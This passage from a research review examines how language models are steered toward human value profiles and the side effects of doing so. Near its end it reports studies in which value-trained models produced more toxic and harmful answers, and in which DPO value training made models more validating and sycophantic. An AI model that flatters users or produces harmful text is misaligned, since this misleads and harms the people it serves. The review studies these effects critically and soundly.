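Human readers rated the reasoning higher than GPT-4o did. In a second study, 52 people gave the ordinary answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 and the answers from the adapters with selected values 3.88, while GPT-4o gave them 3.97 and 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o's lower ratings were partly a penalty for self-interested advice, although it was instructed to ignore the stance. This is plausible, because answers aimed at personal values scored lower than answers aimed at social ones even when only the prompt had changed. But people agreed poorly about logical quality, with a weighted kappa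 of 0.10, so their ratings aren't a precise standard either.

Neither study tested whether people preferred advice that matched their profiles or made better decisions with it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured consistency with the profile instead, because a person's overall opinion of an answer also depends on its style and quality. This is a sensible way to test the steering, but it can't show whether the steering helps people.

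### Training on questionnaire answers

A questionnaire can also supply the training data directly. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rated short statements about values from 1 to 6. To make a value such as security less important to a model, the researchers changed its ratings of all the security statements to 1 and kept its original ratings for the other values. They combined 594 statements with different question wordings to make 16,000 examples, then fine-tuned the models to give the new ratings. This method requires no pairs of responses and no value evaluator.

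On new statements about the target value, the models' ratings fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points. The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled the main value in each post and the verdict expected from someone who cared little about that value. Two people checked 290 of these labels and generally found them reasonable.

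The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities moved toward the expected verdict. Moving ten percentage points from one verdict to its opposite counts as a gain of 20. The average gains were 5.1 for Falcon3-7B, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.5 for Qwen3-8B. So the training affected more than the models' survey answers, but even Qwen's gain equals a shift of only about nine percentage points from one verdict to its opposite.

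Conformity was the clear failure. Its survey ratings fell, but all three models' verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. Most of the conformity statements were about restraint, with words such as "obey" and "follow". When GPT-4o rewrote them to emphasise action, the average shift became positive in every model, with gains of 2.0 to 3.6. Rewriting statements about benevolence, universalism and self-direction to emphasise restraint had the opposite effect. Training on two questionnaires that measure the same value could therefore produce models that behave differently, and a developer would not discover this from the target alone.

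Raising a value worked less well than lowering it, with shifts of only 0.6 to 3.6 in the intended direction. One likely reason is that the models already rated most values highly. The weaker effect limits the method for people who want more of something, such as bolder advice. The experiment changed one value at a time and didn't try to reproduce a real person's profile.

DPO did badly in this comparison, with average gains between −3.6 and 1.1, although it was part of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's best method. Training data may explain the different results. Here DPO used short statements for and against a value, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained their adapters on full answers to dilemmas and tested them on more dilemmas of the same kind. If so, the choice of algorithm may matter less than training on text that resembles what the model will have to write.

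The fine-tuned models also played text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players make choices to reach goals and earn points. Lowering achievement reduced the game scores of all three models, as one would expect from giving success less weight. Lowering power had mixed effects, possibly because the statements about power mostly described legitimate authority and recognition, while the benchmark measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour.

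### Holding the target through a conversation

A student will usually reply to the first piece of advice, perhaps by saying that her parents will be upset or that her friends have already paid for the cabin. Each reply can draw the model away from its target. *Model vs. User* reports a test of steering over ten-turn conversations. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, played the user and pushed for one of two opposing values, while the researchers steered the assistant toward either the same value or the other one.

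The researchers used two pairs of opposing values, self-direction against security and universalism against power, with five scenarios for each. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers tried a fixed system prompt, a prompt with reminders when the assistant drifted, and fixed and adjustable versions of activation steering. To measure the result, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates values from the model's activations after each response.

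Without steering, all three assistants favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the user and the developer's steering pulled in opposite directions, the side that matched this default won in 39 of 48 cases, and it made little difference which side that was. Kim and colleagues also found in single-answer tests that some values were easier to move than others, but here the default often decided which side won.

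Averages over a conversation could hide large changes, as in two comparisons that a test of single answers would have counted as successes. In the first, Qwen had instructions in its system prompt to favour self-direction, while the user argued for security. The gap between the two values on the probe was 2.10 after the first response, but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second onward. In the second, both the system prompt and the user's messages steered the smaller Llama model toward power. It moved toward power for three or four turns, then drifted back and favoured universalism by the seventh.

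Activation steering often held its direction better, but it could make the text incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen toward security at a fixed strength and the user agreed with it, the model began repeating itself, and its coherence score fell to 25 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering. Steering toward self-direction left the text fluent. Adjusting the strength during the conversation reduced the damage but did not prevent it. A developer is more likely to notice this repetition than a model that drifts from its target while writing fluently.

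The user in these conversations was a model instructed to keep pushing, and real people may be less consistent or more persuasive. The probe was only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its scores for the conversations against human judgement. It also measured the gap between two values, so a fall could mean that one value weakened or that the other grew stronger. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a personal target would last through a long exchange. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested only single answers, and their method has to shift the model furthest for people whose priorities differ from its default.

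### Who sets the target

Yao and colleagues suggest three sources for a target: a group of people such as sociologists, survey data from a country or culture, or the individual user. They recognise that the method could also align a model with malicious values. Their formula works with any ten numbers, so preventing this requires rules about who may choose them.

A panel of experts can consider effects on society, but users may reasonably ask who appointed it. Survey respondents described themselves and didn't vote on how a chatbot should advise their neighbours, so a survey may be less democratic than it seems. People can also value something without wanting a machine to encourage it. Someone who scores high on security, for example, may want a chatbot's help taking a risk. *Model vs. User* makes the related point that a model may legitimately offer a view that contrasts with the user's,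 since hearing opposing reasons can soften people's opinions of those who disagree with them.

Letting individuals set their own targets avoids some of these problems, but the advice can affect other people. For a person who strongly valued achievement, independence and resources, all the value-based methods recommended taking the residency, while the ordinary model recommended staying. The calculation left out the values of the neighbours who needed medicine. The advice was still defensible, because the dilemma was written so that either choice would be. But the omission is a reason to restrict personal targets to questions where either choice is defensible, and to keep fixed limits on advice that could seriously harm someone.

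Personal targets also require sensitive data. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say a system should use a person's value profile only with informed consent, which the person can withdraw. Withdrawal is fairly easy in their design because each adapter represents a value rather than a person, so deleting the profile ends the personalisation without retraining. A model trained toward one person's target would keep that person's priorities in its weights until someone deleted the model.

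Consent is harder to secure when a company infers users' values from their behaviour. A user who has never seen a questionnaire may reveal over months of conversation that she cares about security and distrusts authority. Poole and Jahanbakhsh apply the same standard of consent to inferred profiles, but a user can't easily refuse or correct a profile she doesn't know exists.

They also warn that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, which would help anyone trying to influence that person. A travel company with the student's profile could sell her the ski trip as an adventure, and sell it to a more cautious friend by stressing the resort's safety. Poole and Jahanbakhsh didn't measure persuasion, and the small change that human readers noticed gives little idea of how large the effect would be. But they argue that no change to the method can remove the risk, because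 the matching that makes the advice personal also makes it persuasive. They recommend telling users when a system has tailored content to their values. The student could then discount a sales pitch, though she would still have to work out which parts were written for her.

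## How moving one value moves the others

The value circle predicts that a developer will rarely be able to change one value without changing others, even though the target vector has a separate number for each of the ten. Neighbouring values tend to rise together, and a rise in one value often lowers the values opposite it.

Suppose a developer wants the model's advice to the student to express more self-direction but no less conformity. Rewarding answers like the cabin advice for their self-direction also makes the model more likely to oppose conformity. A better answer might suggest that she choose her own dates and agree on them with her parents, but PPO can reinforce that answer only if the model writes it during training.

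### Do models share the human pattern?

The circle describes people's values, and a language model's values need not have the same structure. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the 57-item portrait questionnaire. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five prompts, with all the questions in one session. The researchers compared the correlations among the models' answers with those among the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

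With the standard instructions, the model's answers did not reproduce the human correlations. The most successful prompt, the "value anchor", told the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". With this prompt, both the ranking of the values and the correlations among them came close to the human data. The remaining prompts gave the model a name, demographic details or a short character sketch.

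One likely reason is that 300 sessions with identical instructions differ mostly at random, so there is little consistent variation to correlate. An anchor changes one priority, and the model then adjusts its other answers to fit a person with that priority. So a prompt about one value can shift the others in roughly the pattern seen in humans. But the model gave these questionnaire answers in character, and training a model on one value might have different effects.

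### Measuring the side effects

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how trying to change one value affects all ten. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. For each scene and each of 56 value items, they generated one action that expresses the item and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. In a scene about a family breakfast, for example, savouring pancakes with plenty of syrup expresses hedonism, and skipping one's own coffee to cook for the children suppresses it.

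The model under test rates each action on a five-point scale, which the researchers convert to a score from −1 to 1. They reverse the sign for actions that suppress the item, then average the items under each basic value. They do this before and after an intervention, such as a new prompt, and divide each value's average change by the size of the gain on the target:

normalised shift = average change in the value / |gain on the target value|

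Here is how this would work for a prompt meant to raise security, with invented scores:

| Value | Before | After | Change | Normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (target) | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +1.0 |
| Conformity | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.5 |
| Self-direction | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.08 | −0.4 |
| Hedonism | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

If another prompt raised security by 0.40 and conformity by the same 0.10, conformity's normalised shift would be 0.25, so the second prompt would be more precise. The ratio becomes unreliable when the gain is small. One of the real prompts raised DeepSeek-V3.2's security score by only 0.02, so a random change of 0.02 in any other value would produce a normalised shift of 1.

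A developer would most want this figure, but Chen and Shen's results tables don't include it. They mostly report a second measure, which tests whether two values change in the same scenes. Suppose security rises by 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in four scenes. If conformity rises by 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, the rank correlation between the changes is 1. If conformity's changes come in the reverse order, the correlation is −1, even though conformity still rises by 0.1 on average.

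The researchers calculate this correlation for every pair of values and combine the results into a single score for the whole system, which they call a tax. The tax measures how closely changes are linked, not how large they are. If a prompt raised security by 0.4 and conformity by 0.3 in every scene, there would be no variation to correlate, and the tax would not reflect a large side effect. The correlations also don't show which value in a pair affects the other. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) raises this question by treating values as causally related.

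### Large gains, small correlations

Chen and Shen tried to strengthen security and to suppress power, hedonism and stimulation. Their prompts contained two, four or eight examples of decisions that favoured or rejected the target value. The table gives the results with eight examples. A positive gain means the value moved in the intended direction.

| Model | Security | Power | Hedonism | Stimulation | System-level tax |
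|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.10–0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.14 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.09–0.12 |

Gains varied widely, and GPT-4o-mini moved the wrong way on stimulation no matter how many examples it was given. The tax hardly varied. It was 0.13 both when Gemini's hedonism moved by 0.83 and when GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.06.

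The published formula cannot produce these numbers, because its result is always at least 1. It squares all the correlations, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by √10. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten diagonal entries in the correlation table alone add 10 to the sum, which makes the minimum result √10/√10 = 1. The paper's heatmaps leave out the diagonal, so the calculation probably did too.

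Leaving it out doesn't remove the whole discrepancy. Under the formula, the system-level tax should be a kind of average of the ten values' individual taxes. A chart in Chen and Shen's conference version shows individual taxes of about 0.25 to 0.55 for GPT-4o, well above the system-level figures for GPT-4o-mini. Dividing by 10 instead of √10 would make the two sets of figures consistent, if the different model names refer to the same experiment. A tax of 0.12 would then mean a typical correlation of about 0.13 between two values.

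That is close to what chance would produce. The test set's 9,002 actions come from about 80 scenes. If each scene counts as one sample, unrelated changes would typically have a correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative, and the tax would be about 0.11. The paper also reports that the tax falls unevenly across values, with Gini coefficients (a measure of inequality) of 0.07 to 0.16. Chance alone would give a coefficient of about 0.11, by a rough calculation.

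Chen and Shen checked that the tax stayed stable when they repeatedly drew 80% of the scenes, but a chance correlation across all the scenes would also appear in most of those samples. Shuffling the order of the scenes separately for each value and recalculating the tax would show how much of it is noise. Testing each model twice with no intervention would also help, because some scores would change even then. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that models' answers to value questions swing when someone repeats the question, though they cluster around a common core.

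### Conformity, tradition and security

Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest individual taxes. These values are neighbours on the circle, and Chen and Shen take this as evidence that the changes follow its structure. This is plausible, since all three concern order and restraint. But a high tax shows only that a value's changes are linked with those of other values, not which ones or in which direction. The researchers also found strong links between distant values, which would fit the theory if those values moved in opposite directions. A better test would check whether the correlations fall steadily from positive to negative as values get farther apart on the circle.

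The repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every prompt for a given model starts from the same "before" scores, and a quirk in those scores could make the same values stand out each time. The researchers add that high-tax values show stronger shifts in individual answers, which they call amplification. But the chart axis that supports this claim shows the tax itself, so high-tax values will naturally score higher on it.

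### Fine-tuning compared with DPO

Chen and Shen also trained Qwen with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The text describes supervised fine-tuning as achieving higher gains with a modest tax, and DPO as reaching comparable or higher gains at a steeper cost. For suppressing power, the figures contradict the first part. DPO's gain reached 0.125, while supervised fine-tuning never got above 0.029. The averages over the saved versions of each model vary by target:

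| Target | Gain, DPO | Gain, fine-tuning | Tax, DPO | Tax, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.091 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Power | 0.093 | −0.011 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| Security | −0.148 | −0.118 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Stimulation | 0.081 | 0.253 | 0.111 | 0.110 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gained more only for stimulation. On power, it had a lower tax but barely moved the target, so it can't count as more efficient there. The differences in tax are also small compared with the uncertainty in the measure.

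The results for the target values are more useful. Both kinds of training lowered security on average when they were meant to raise it, although prompts raised it in the same model. A developer would need scores from before and after training to notice this. It is still unclear whether the other values moved together more than they would by chance, and analysing the normalised shifts would be a good way to find out.

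### When a side effect is welcome

Chen and Shen count any linked change as a tax, even if people would like the result, because it gives the developer less precise control. That makes sense if the developer wants to change only one value. But most developers who raise benevolence would want universalism to rise too, because otherwise the model may have become kinder only to the people close to the user. On the question about hitmen, an answer that warns the user supports security, conformity and benevolence at once, and nobody would want to separate them there.

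Some side effects are clearly bad. In one of Chen and Shen's examples, a model describes what it would do at a crowded community health fair. At first it guides families to the services they need and offers to watch their children. When prompted to suppress the value of power, it stands back, waits quietly and lets families manage on their own. The prompt seems to have discouraged taking charge even when that would help. The researchers chose their examples to show large changes, so we can't tell from this one how often the problem occurs.

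To tell the two kinds of change apart, a developer has to decide how, if at all, the other nine values should move. The developer could record that decision as a target vector, as in BaseAlign, or as limits, such as allowing security to rise only if self-direction falls by less than 0.1. Neither method would have caught the problem at the health fair unless the developer had thought to protect benevolence.

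### Value profiles and harmful answers

Other side effects appear in a model's behaviour. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B toward 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with one value or one higher-order group rated 6 and everything else 1. The other 140 came from real respondents in the European Social Survey, ten for each extreme profile. The models were trained to write arguments that matched their profile and then to give a level of agreement with statements about values.

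The researchers gave the models 3,000 openings likely to lead to toxic text and 17,700 about demographic groups that people often disparage. The table compares the average of the 154 models with other versions of Llama 2.

| Version of Llama 2 | Probability of toxic text | Negative text about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on Alpaca's instructions | 4.9% | 15.9% |
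| Trained to summarise dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Given a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained toward a value profile | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Toxicity rose from 17.0% to 30.9%, and no other version showed nearly as large an increase. Toxic training data can't easily explain this, because only five of the more than 8,000 samples had a toxicity score above 50%. The rise in negative text about groups is weaker evidence about the effect of values, since every kind of fine-tuning in the study increased it.

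To find out which values were responsible for which harms, Choi and colleagues gave the models harmful requests in 25 categories and compared the answers with each model's profile:

- **Hedonism:** models with a higher priority on it gave more harmful answers about sexual content, child abuse, physical harm and political campaigning.
- **Power:** a higher priority went with more hate speech and discrimination, but less deception, physical violence, terrorism and invasion of privacy.
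- **Achievement:** a higher priority went with less hate speech and sexual content.

Choi and colleagues explain these links with research on people, such as studies that connect hedonism with delinquency. Some of the explanations seem to come after the fact. One would expect power to encourage violence, but it did the opposite. The researchers suggest this is because many of the training arguments that appeal to power are arguments for preventing violence. If so, the effect came from the examples as much as from the value. With ten values and 25 categories, there are also 250 possible links, and about 12 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

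They then tested whether telling a model to disregard a value would reduce the related harm. They used the categories with the strongest positive links to each value, which were adult content for self-direction, and deception and political campaigning for universalism. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, with 5 being the most harmful.

| Category | Original model, no instruction | Value-trained, no instruction | Told to be safe | Told to disregard the value | Both |
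|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Political campaigning | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

The last four columns are for models trained toward the value in question. Telling these models to disregard that value reduced harm more than telling them to be safe. But none of the prompts told a model to disregard an unrelated value, so any instruction to hold back might have the same effect. In newer models without value training (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5), the ordinary safety instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons.

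In the first two columns, even the models trained toward the supposedly risky value gave slightly less harmful answers than the original model, which also weakens the claim that value training makes models more harmful. A positive link between a value and harm means only that models with a higher priority on that value gave more harmful answers than other value-trained models. The strongest evidence of harm is therefore the increase in toxic text, which comes from one small model and one training method.

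### What ordinary preference training changes

Preference training can shift values too, but preference judgements alone won't reveal by how much. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used a language model to label the values in four preference datasets, including hh-rlhf. They used everyday terms such as honesty and empathy instead of Schwartz's ten values, and selected pairs in which only one response expressed a given value. Their counts show how often that response was also the preferred one:

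| Value | Pairs | Response expressing the value preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | 8,543 | 52% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% |
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% |
| Violence | 637 | 36% |

Ordinary preference training on these pairs would therefore discourage deception and violence, but it would also slightly discourage honesty, even if nobody intended it. Perhaps in some pairs the model honestly said it couldn't answer, and that response lost to a more helpful one. Obi and colleagues found no such differences in hh-rlhf, but their categories mostly reflected the topic of the request.

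The labels are more reliable for some values than for others, so small differences deserve caution. When three people checked samples, they confirmed 84% of the honesty labels but only 38% of the empathy labels. Arora and colleagues think people rarely notice empathy because they expect it from every chatbot.

They then used the pairs to train models toward each of 15 values with DPO, reversing the preference whenever the rejected response expressed the value. They started from eight versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, some with no earlier alignment training. Training toward one value also led models to express related values and sometimes contrasting ones, much as one would expect from the value circle, even though these values come from a different list. Training toward positive values also made the models safer, another welcome side effect. The amount of data varied a hundredfold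 across values, so a weak side effect for a rare value may reflect less training.

Training toward any of the 15 values also made the models use more human-like language and become more validating and sycophantic. This change might not show up in a value vector, because none of Schwartz's ten values distinguishes kindness from flattery. Values as different as legality and violence had the same effect, so the cause may be the preference data or DPO itself. Training another model on randomly chosen pairs from the same datasets would help test this.
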